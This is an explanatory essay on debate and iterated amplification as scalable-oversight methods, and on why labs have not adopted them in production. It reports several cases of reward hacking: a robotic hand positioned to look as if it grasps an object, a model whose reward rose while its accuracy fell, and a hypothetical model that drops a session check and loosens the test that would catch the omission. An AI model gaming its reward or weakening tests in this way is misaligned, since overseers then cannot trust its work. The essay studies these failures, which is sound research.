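# Why AI labs have made little production use of debate and iterated amplification

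## The problem the two methods address, and what counts as adoption

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training AI systems on work that people cannot judge unaided. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. In debate, one copy of a model attacks another copy's answer in front of a judge, whose verdict determines the reward for each. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by asking copies of the model easier ones and combining their answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer on its own, and the cycle repeats with harder questions. Both methods belong to scalable oversight, which seeks ways for a weaker judge, human or machine, to supervise a system whose work it cannot check unaided.

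The people who proposed debate and iterated amplification were well placed to get them used, because they ran teams inside the leading labs, and one later ran his own lab. The same circle at OpenAI also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model according to people's preferences among its outputs. RLHF spread across the industry, but debate and amplification did not. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there was "no documented case" of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, using scalable oversight protocols in production.

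### When approval stops tracking quality

A model learns from a training signal, which is some measure of how well it is doing. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) sorts tasks by where this signal can come from. A program can keep score in a game of Go or check that a list of numbers is in order. For many other tasks, a person can either do the work for the model to copy or judge the model's attempt. But nobody can reliably do either for the design of a complicated transit system, or for every detail of the security of a large computer network.

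Large code changes are becoming work of this kind. Suppose an engineer asks a model to replace the login system of a busy web service. The model returns a change to sixty files with a clear summary, and every test passes. The engineer has an hour, reads the files that look important, and approves the change. Now suppose the model could have written either a sound version or a broken one, and the engineer could not tell them apart in an hour. The broken version drops the check that cancels old sessions and loosens the test that would have caught the omission. If approval is the reward, both versions earn it, so training does not favour the sound one. It will favour the broken one if that version is easier to write or reads more cleanly.

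The login system is a made-up example, but reviewers do face this pressure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. It also studied past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. By Anthropic's own account, then, very good engineers were missing some bugs that could have been caught.

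Giving reviewers more time would solve only part of the problem. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an experiment in which people checked a model's summaries with no time limit and still missed over half of the critical errors. They cite another in which people missed security holes that a coding assistant had introduced. They class the difficulty as fundamental, meaning that fully solving it would require a method other than RLHF.

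Bodkin and colleagues point out that researchers have defined scalable oversight in two ways. A 2016 definition is about making a limited amount of human oversight go far enough, while a 2022 definition is about supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills involved. They expect the volume of AI-written code to overwhelm reviewers long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand. This matters for adoption because the 2018 proposals aim mainly at the second problem, and a lab that is only short of reviewing hours can probably use a simpler remedy, such as an automated first reader.

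Reward hacking occurs when a model earns high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object in a 3D environment, and people rated its attempts from flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the raters' viewpoint and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. This required no intent to deceive. The raters could not see depth, so training rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the object.

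In language models, the telltale sign is that reward and real performance diverge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, where researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In their ordinary single-player set-up, reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The researchers could see the fall only because the problems had known answers. On a task without known answers, a lab would have seen only the rising reward.

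### How a lab trains a model, and where the two methods would fit

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate good responses to example requests. After that, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

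Tülu 3, a model whose full training recipe is public, used about a million examples for the supervised stage, about a million pairs of outputs for the preference stage, and only about ten thousand prompts for a final round of reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Later recipes use much more reinforcement learning, sometimes over several rounds, but have the same basic components. Recipes differ most in the source of the reward.

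**RLHF.** People compare outputs, usually two at a time, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the output the person preferred and $y_l$ for the one they rejected. The reward model $r_\phi$ then learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss is small when the reward model gives the preferred output a much higher score. The lab then adjusts the main model $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

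$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\big),$$

which is the average predicted reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model $\pi_0$. Human judgement enters this procedure only through the choice of $y_w$ over $y_l$. If the labellers prefer the broken login system, the reward model learns to prefer it too, and a stronger optimiser only makes things worse.

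Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model as the judge. It is cheap and flexible, since a lab can ask a model to judge almost anything. Kenton and colleagues think labs could naturally use a previous generation of model to judge the next one. The judge would then be weaker than the system it judges, which is the scalable oversight problem with a model in place of the human.

**Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the judge with a program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, gives a unit test and an exact-match check as typical examples. Fatigue and a confident tone do not affect a program. But it measures only what somebody wrote it to measure, and a model that can edit the login tests can pass them without doing the job. Much valuable work, such as open-ended research or summarizing a very long document, has no such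 program.

Debate would be used at the judging step of RLHF or RLAIF. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats it as a different procedure for labelling rewards, and compares a judge who sees only an answer with one who also sees the output of an adversarial exchange. In the login example, a second copy of the model would earn reward for persuading the engineer that the change is bad. Its best move should be to point out the missing session check, which the engineer can verify in a minute. One of the main questions in later experiments was whether pointing out real faults is in fact a better move than inventing plausible ones.

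A lab could use amplification earlier, during supervised training. The engineer would break the review, or the job itself, into questions small enough to answer well, such as whether anything in a folder changes how sessions end, or whether the edited tests still check what they checked before. Copies of the model would answer these questions, and the engineer would combine the answers into a training example for the model to imitate. A lab could also use the engineer and the copies together as the judge in reinforcement learning. Both uses supply better labels without changing the optimiser, so a lab with a working RLHF system already has much of what it needs.

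Debate carries an alignment tax, the usual term for the money, time or model performance that a lab gives up to use a safety method. The paper that introduced debate, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), warns that agents trained to debate use more computation than agents trained to answer directly, and that debate might therefore lose to less safe methods that need less computation. A lab has to generate the opponent's arguments as well as the answers, and the judge has more to read. In the Google DeepMind experiment, roughly half of each training batch went to teaching the model its role as critic, the player that looks for faults in the other's output.

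High cost alone does not stop labs from adopting a method, though. Lambert describes RLHF as far more expensive than supervised fine-tuning but crucial wherever absolute performance matters, and labs pay for it. Cost becomes a reason not to adopt a method when the lab gets too little benefit in return, or when the benefit comes too late for the lab to notice.

### What would count as adoption

Production adoption means that a lab uses a method to supply reward or training data for a model it releases. This standard is demanding, but RLHF met it, and it matches the purpose of debate and iterated amplification, which were both proposed in 2018 as ways to generate a training signal.

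Two weaker outcomes are easy to confuse with adoption. In the first, a lab puts a component of the idea into a product or an internal tool. Anthropic's automated reviewer, for example, checks proposed code changes for defects before they merge. It is a useful critic in the everyday sense, but a tool can help people find bugs without contributing any reward to a model's training. In the second, a lab publishes an experiment. Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a capable model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on mathematics problems. They did this to study reward hacking, and their paper does not connect the resulting model to a release.

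Using part of either method does not by itself count as adopting it. If a lab trained a released model with a judge that reads a critic's notes, the lab would have adopted a critic in production. This would be debate only if the critic were also a player in the game, earning reward based on the judge's verdict. Similarly, labs often fine-tune one model on another's outputs, but this is amplification only if an overseer produced the outputs by splitting hard questions into easier ones for copies of the model, and the cycle then repeated.

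All of this depends on what labs choose to publish, and they publish only part of their training recipes. Lambert writes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of how they train them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on a hundred questions about disclosure, including whether they reveal every stage of a model's development and the learning objective at each stage. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the fall partly reflects a harder test, since more than half of the questions were new and some of the old ones had become stricter. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Even the Google DeepMind debate paper, which discloses a great deal, relies on a proprietary dataset and training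 algorithm.

A missing report is therefore weak evidence of non-use. The statement by Bodkin and colleagues is also weak evidence, because it is one sentence in a paper about something else and they had no special access to information about the labs' training runs. The evidence that Google does not use debate in production is somewhat stronger. Kenton and colleagues, writing from inside the company in August 2026, believed theirs was the first work to show that full-scale debate training of this sort reduces reward hacking with highly capable models on tasks the models had not already mastered. It would be odd for them to believe this if debate were already part of Google's standard training. No statement from inside OpenAI or Anthropic is as direct, so unreported use at those two labs remains possible, though not very likely.

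### The people and their employers

Some of these eight people proposed one of the methods, and others became its champions, employees who work to get a method used inside their organisation. Several did both, and most of them changed employers.

- Paul Christiano: OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, then the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that he founded; the US AI Safety Institute from 2024.
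- Geoffrey Irving: OpenAI from mid-2017, DeepMind from 2019, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) from 2024.
- Dario Amodei: OpenAI until the end of 2020, where he was Christiano's manager; chief executive of Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021.
- Beth Barnes: OpenAI in 2020; later the founder of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.
- Jan Leike: DeepMind until 2020, where he proposed recursive reward modelling, a related method that trains models to help people evaluate other models so that the evaluation can become the reward; OpenAI from early 2021 to May 2024; then Anthropic.
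- Samuel Bowman: New York University from 2016, and Anthropic as well from 2022.
- Zachary Kenton: Google DeepMind, as of August 2026.
- Rohin Shah: Google DeepMind, as of August 2026.

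## Iterated amplification at OpenAI, 2017 to 2021

Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 already interested in amplification as a way to overcome the limits of RLHF. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the version that OpenAI eventually tested, a loop between an overseer, $H$, and a model, $X$, which at first answers at random.

### The loop, step by step

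1. $H$ takes a question $Q$ and writes an easier subquestion that would help to answer it. A copy of $X$ answers. $H$ reads the answer, writes the next subquestion, and continues for a fixed number of turns.
2. $H$ combines the subanswers into an answer $A$ to the original question.
3. $X$ trains on the pair $(Q, A)$ by ordinary supervised learning, so that it comes to give $A$ straight away, without the subquestions.
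4. The loop starts again with the improved $X$ as the assistant.

The paper writes $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the overseer and the copies working together. If $X_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds, the aim of each round is

$$X_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n),$$

and the gap between the two sides is whatever $X$ fails to pick up in training. Nothing outside the loop keeps score. The only standard for a good answer is the one implicit in how $H$ picks subquestions and weighs the replies, so on real tasks the overseer has to be a person, or a model trained to imitate one.

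One of the paper's puzzles involves following a permutation, a table that sends each number to another number. For example, the table might be 1→3, 3→5, 5→2, 2→7, 7→8, 8→4, 4→6, 6→1, and the question might be where someone who starts at 1 will be after four steps. The overseer can look up single entries and knows one rule: to take $2k$ steps, take $k$ steps and then $k$ more.

In round one $X$ is useless, so $H$ can only answer questions short enough to settle by looking up entries in the table. Two steps from 1 lead to 3 and then 5, so the answer is 5. Two steps from 5 lead to 2 and then 7, so the answer is 7. $H$ produces many such answers for many different tables, and $X$ learns to answer two-step questions about any table it sees.

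In round two $H$ takes on the four-step question. $H$ asks one copy of $X$ for the number two steps from 1 and gets 5, then asks another copy for the number two steps from 5 and gets the answer, 7, without looking at the table. $X$ then learns to answer four-step questions directly, so in round three $H$ can manage eight steps, again with only two subquestions. After $n$ rounds the model handles $2^n$ steps, and $H$ does no more work per question than at the start. Christiano and colleagues say that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of $H$.

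This carries over to designing a transit system, or to the login change in the earlier example, only if hard questions can be broken into parts. More exactly, a person with several copies of $X$ has to do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the improvement can be small and the collaboration very inefficient, because $X$ can learn from even a slightly better answer. They also expect copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than people, because the copies can work one after another and there are no careers or rivalries to manage.

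The method also works only if errors don't accumulate. Suppose $X$ is right on 99% of two-step questions and its mistakes are independent. A four-step answer needs two correct subanswers, so it is right about 98% of the time. A 64-step answer needs 32, so its accuracy is about 72%, and any mistakes $X$ makes when imitating the result lower it further. On a puzzle with exact answers, more training can push the 99% close enough to 100% that long answers remain reliable. It is much less clear whether anyone could do this for judgements about risk or cost.

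### Five puzzles with a program as overseer

The 2018 experiments covered five puzzles of this kind. In each, the model received a large body of facts, such as a table or a graph, and answered questions about it. A hand-written program took the overseer's place. A second model learned to predict the program's decisions, so the researchers did not have to run the program every time.

| Task | Typical question | Calls to the program |
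|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does $x$ end up after $k$ steps? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of $x$, given a chain of definitions? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values matching this pattern add up to? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing $x$? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is $t$ from $s$? | 24,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. The amplified models solved the same tasks with, at worst, a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification needed at most tens of thousands of decompositions, and no correct answers beyond the single facts that the overseer could look up. Having a person supply that many decompositions would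 have been expensive but feasible, unlike having a person supply tens of millions of answers.

Training converged, but it could easily have settled on nonsense, because the model learns from a target built partly out of its own earlier answers, and its first answers are nonsense. The researchers used a running average of recent versions of $X$ as the assistant, which seemed in early trials to make training steadier.

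But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments gave no information about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, which was the most important assumption. The program's rules for splitting a question were correct by construction, and the experiments used no human overseers or natural language. The researchers also started from a set of training questions that already covered every subquestion the program would ask. On a realistic task, somebody would have to construct that set.

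### Ought's tests with people

Ought, a research non-profit, worked on the part that the puzzles had left out. Its experiments used human participants and no machine learning. Evans, who helped run them, said they were meant to show how viable amplification, debate and related approaches were.

After reading Christiano's writing on amplification, Shlegeris proposed a game called "relay programming", in which a chain of people solve a problem that none of them has time to solve alone. His example was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged into exactly five cubes. Ought ran the game between September and November 2018. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that the relays solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person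 working alone.

A player later recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The work went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber thought the experiment settled little, because the groups had struggled and he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were responsible. The relay also differed from amplification in that each player inherited the whole problem and everyone's notes, while a copy of $X$ gets one small question and doesn't need the rest.

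Another of Ought's experiments came closer. Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see only one step of an argument can together tell a true claim from a false one. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then built a small tree of supporting subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, the claim failed.

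The researchers analysed 49 of these trees. Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% with one layer of evidence, and 69% with two. With two layers, the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. These figures overstate accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-offs separately for each depth after seeing the data. Under a different rule for pooling the judgements, two-layer accuracy was only 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought called the method "brittle" in its current form. It also said it could not tell from the data whether two layers were better than one.

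Some of the mistakes show what judges can miss when they see only a fragment of a text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which seemed to fit. Anyone who had read the whole review would have known that the characters were immature people in their twenties, since one was a college graduate. But the evidence was scattered across the review, and the second expert could not fit it into a short quotation. In other trees, the subclaims looked sufficient but contained a leap that the judges missed. Ought proposed larger trees, simpler steps and rebuttals in the expert's own words, but had not yet tried any of them.

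Ought later focused on its product Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise academic papers. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. Ought's founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, continued to argue for systems whose reasoning people could supervise step by step, and Ought published a software library for building tasks out of many small calls to a model. The idea of decomposition therefore reached users, but amplification also requires training a model on the combined answers.

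### Summarising whole books

OpenAI's own work with human overseers was running late. Christiano had hoped to get RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and to build a first amplification prototype on them around the end of that year. He later estimated that both timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. RLHF had to come first because amplification with human overseers also requires learning from scarce and expensive human judgements. It also had to come first because, before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to had thought even RLHF was impractical. In mid-2017 he and his colleague Alec Radford tried a prototype on LSTM networks, an older kind of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up.

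In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure and finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. He later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. Some of the team went on to apply RLHF in production, which led to InstructGPT. Others began to study tasks where people needed a model's help with the subtasks.

That second line of work produced the largest test of decomposition with human feedback. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models from the GPT-3 family to summarise entire books. The books in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words, but the models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. The labellers also could not read a whole book for every judgement, which the researchers estimated would cost over fifty times as much per example.

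A fixed rule cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. It also saw as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, so that it had some idea of the story so far. At any step, a labeller could write a summary for the model to imitate or compare two of the model's summaries. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, then used reinforcement learning to train the summarising model against it. This was RLHF, but above the lowest level labellers could work from the model's summaries instead of the book's text.

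Wu and colleagues ran their final test on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores, but on average they scored much higher.

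The weaknesses were close to those the theory would predict. Ratings for whole books were much lower than for any single step, because mistakes at each level fed into the next. The labellers could do little about this because they judged each summary against the text directly beneath it in the tree, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary looked fine. The model also lacked context. When somebody asks for the heroine's hand in one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model reported a proposal of marriage, although the chapter makes it clear that the request was for a dance. Wu and colleagues worry more about losing details that are too small to survive any chapter summary but together form a major theme of the book, such as slight signs of growing resentment. Many of the summaries also read like lists of events.

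Training on the upper levels did not help. A model trained only on the first small branch of the tree, a group of ten to thirteen passages and the summary that joins them, did about as well as models trained on the whole tree. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. This is a problem for amplification, because the method should be most useful at the upper levels, where a person judges something too large to read. One charitable explanation is that the tasks throughout the tree were so similar that the model had little left to learn higher up. Wu and colleagues suspected two causes. They had improvised the training schedule, and each new version of the model gave the upper levels inputs unlike those used in their training.

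Ordinary RLHF also did well in the same project. On single passages, a small model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries, and comparisons took a third as long to collect as written summaries. Anyone at OpenAI reading the paper for methods to use in the next model would probably have adopted RLHF without the summarization tree.

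Wu and colleagues describe their method as a specific instance of iterated amplification, with a fixed decomposition, and also as a form of recursive reward modelling. The method left out the step that trains one model to summarise a book directly. That step would have needed a far longer context window and saved little computation, since most of the computation went into processing the individual passages. The 2018 puzzle experiments had included this step, but they didn't involve people. In both projects, a program split up the tasks. OpenAI never published a test in which human overseers broke up hard questions in their own way, a model learned to give their combined answers, and the cycle repeated.

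Christiano, who had designed the original loop, left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical work, months before the book paper appeared. The subject still had an advocate there in Leike, who took over the team and had proposed a closely related method. But Leike preferred a version that used models to help people evaluate.

### Whether hard problems come apart

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that amplification failed because its main assumption is false. In 2022 he attacked all proposals that depend on breaking problems into parts, in a piece he labelled an uncharitable rant and not his considered view. His example was any company with more than a dozen employees. Most of the staff are decent people trying to help, but the organisation still divides intellectual work badly because coordination is hard and the boundaries between jobs are hard to draw. A business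 owner and a lawyer will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows the law. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries but have found no general solution.

Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, and gives production lines as an example. But a general method for supervising AI needs nearly all problems to divide well, including their subproblems, and one piece that doesn't can spoil the result. An engineer in the same discussion gave a practical reason why problems can be hard to divide. On his projects, the best way to fix a fault in a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm, and only someone who understood both would have thought of it.

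Wentworth also cited the relay experiment. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem alone. This is weak evidence, because the account is second-hand and the experiment's organiser thought it showed very little. The book summaries, which Wentworth mentions only in passing as an easy case, support his view better. The researchers had picked a task that divides unusually neatly, and they had a capable model and trained labellers, but important context was still lost between the pieces.

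Wei Dai, who had long criticised amplification on other grounds, objected to the comparison with companies. Economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to people having different goals, and copies of one model might all have the same goals. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly did want the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He also worried that if many copies pass messages up a large tree of assistants, the process will select for messages that copies readily pass on, which need not be true.

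Rohin Shah, one of the Google DeepMind researchers listed above, made the most practical reply. He pointed out that a company has to teach its way of working to every new employee. With amplification, one model fills every position, so the designers can put a great deal of effort into a good procedure and only have to do so once. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if so much depended on it, people should already be testing such procedures on human teams. Shah also argued that size could change what is possible. If each copy can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds approximate an organisation of $2^{100}$ workers. Wentworth was not persuaded, because organisations generally seem to get worse as they grow.

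Shah had also expected the relay to go badly. Before anyone played, he guessed that the group would take more than fifty times as long as he would to solve the puzzle about cubes. A believer in decomposition could therefore expect the result and keep his view, which makes the relay a poor test of the disagreement. Shah said he would have been considerably more hopeful with thirty minutes per player.

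Christiano's explanation is that the models were too small. In 2023 he wrote that he had expected debate and decomposition to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, and that he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Curie was a mid-sized GPT-3 model that outsiders estimate had about seven billion parameters, close to the smaller of the two models in the book project. A model a hundred times larger would have about 700 billion parameters, four times as many as the largest GPT-3. Parameter counts are a crude measure, and he did not say which results he would have counted as interesting. But if he is even roughly right, his team could not have succeeded with any model OpenAI had while he was there.

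He applied this to his own years at OpenAI. Most of the follow-up work to RLHF had not gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only afterwards, so he thought the best argument against that work having had much impact was that people could simply have waited. This explanation fits the period up to 2021 well, but it does not account for the years since, when the labs have had much stronger models and still have not published an attempt to train a released one with the 2018 loop.

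## Debate at OpenAI, 2018 to 2020

Irving, Christiano and Amodei arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better, according to OpenAI's 2018 paper on debate. Amplification needs an overseer who knows how to split a hard question into easier ones. In debate, the two opponents split the question, because each tries to direct the judge to the weakest part of the other's case.

### The rules of the game

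1. Two agents, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner's gain equals the loser's loss.

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, $R_{\text{Alice}} + R_{\text{Bob}} = 0$, and Alice gains nothing by leaving one of Bob's mistakes unchallenged. The researchers considered rewarding both agents whenever both were honest, but they had no definition of honesty to build into the reward, and the agents could have colluded by telling lies that were consistent with each other.

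Only training requires the full exchange. Afterwards, the model can answer at step 2 and stop. People don't have to judge every training debate, because a second model can learn to predict their verdicts, much as the reward model does in RLHF.

The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali had already beaten her original answer.

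This debate follows one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments, without covering the merits of every destination. A game of Go similarly follows one line through the tree of possible moves, and an amateur can tell who won a game between professionals by counting the score, without understanding the moves. Irving and his co-authors hoped that judging a debate would be similar. Their hope depends on what they call their central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

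### Why a weak judge might be enough

The paper supports this hope with a theorem about an idealised judge, a computer program $H$ that runs in polynomial time. Its running time therefore grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of feasible computation.

Without help, the judge $H$ can answer only the questions it can solve itself. If one agent may offer evidence $x$ for $H$ to check, $H$ can also settle questions in NP, the class of problems where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. A large sudoku, for example, is hard to solve but easy to check. Irving and his co-authors place ordinary reinforcement learning at this level, since the judge has to recognise a good answer when it sees one.

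An opponent takes the judge further. Bob can now respond to $x$ with any objection $y$, and Alice wins only if her evidence survives all of them:

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q, x, y).$$

More turns add more layers of "there is a statement such that, for every reply". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponential time. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

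Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She has to break her total down, so she says there are five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second figure is right, so Bob challenges the first. Alice says there are three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. Bob challenges the second figure. She says there is one from 6 to 8 and one from 9 to 10. Bob challenges the second claim, and Alice has to name a prime in that range. She says 9. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3 and rules against her.

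The judge only had to add small numbers and check one of them. Doubling the range adds one round, so a range of $2^{1000}$ numbers needs about a thousand rounds, even though no computer could go through the whole list. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning challenge.

But Bob always knew which half was wrong. For a range of $2^{1000}$ numbers, the best counting method the paper cites takes around $2^{500}$ steps, which is also infeasible. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The researchers called the argument an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They hoped that the limit on what a model could safely learn would come from the model, and no longer from the person judging it.

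### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The paper's only machine-learning experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers first trained the judge, a small neural network, to name a digit from a few pixels chosen at random from the pen strokes. Only the two debaters saw the full image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

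| Pixels the judge saw | Random pixels | Debate, liar free to change the lie | Debate, liar committed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures are the share of images that the judge identified correctly. Debate helped a great deal, but about half of the gain with six pixels, and about two-thirds with four, came from making the liar name one false digit at the start and stick to it. The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspected that their rules were the cause, because debaters could show only inked pixels. An honest debater therefore could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

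This result is weak evidence about debate in language. A debater could choose pixels misleadingly but could not show a false one, whereas a sentence can be false, vague, or true but misleading. The researchers also did not train any debaters. A search program picked each move by trying 10,000 continuations and running the judge on the final positions. This was feasible because a debate lasted six moves and the judge was a small network. The baseline was random pixels, so some of the improvement may have come from showing the judge well-chosen pixels, which could have helped even without an opponent.

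OpenAI also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs. Two players saw a cat or a dog, argued in ordinary English about which it was, and could each reveal a single pixel to a judge. In informal play, the honest player usually won. For instance, a liar who called a cat's green eye a blade of grass had to explain why there was no green above or below it. Irving and his co-authors admitted that someone could accept this result but doubt that debate would work on hard moral questions, where judges start with strong opinions.

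### Replacing the models with people

Language models in 2018 could not hold a serious argument, but many of the doubts about debate concerned the human judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who was then also at OpenAI, argued that researchers did not need better models to test whether people can judge debates. Experts could play the part of the strong model, and laypeople could judge them. The open questions were about bias, patience, and whether training or careful selection produces better judges. Machine-learning researchers had little practice in answering these, so Irving and Askell wanted labs to hire social scientists, and OpenAI planned to employ some full-time.

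The experiments followed in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

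The early debates were far from reliable. Debaters exchanged free text in messages of up to 350 characters. The judges were workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and they tended to rush. The team then found clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate and could question the debaters, but the results were still unreliable. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to take control of the conversation.

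At this point the team dropped its plan to compare judges' accuracy statistically with and without debate. Instead, it looked for ways to cheat under the current rules, then changed the rules to prevent them. This found flaws quickly, but it leaves outsiders with a list of problems and repairs rather than a measured success rate. The people who designed each repair also judged whether it seemed to help.

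The team divided debates into rounds to stop evasion. Each side made two to four short claims, the other side objected, and the next round dealt only with one disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. This structure closely follows the prime-counting game, but ambiguity immediately became a problem when the debates were in English. In one debate about an iceberg with a bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice with its air or the ice alone. On one reading the displacement doesn't increase, and on the other the increase doesn't make the water spill over. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part under attack, and the honest side had trouble exposing the switch in 250 characters.

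The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier version of its opponent. With AI debaters, the system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning would help its side later. The honest debater can then attack the claim the copy consistently gives, or show the judge that its answers contradict each other. Human debaters can't be copied, so they went back to the earlier point and replayed the debate when an answer surprised the opponent. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice. In theory, with debaters of unlimited computing power, it extends the questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

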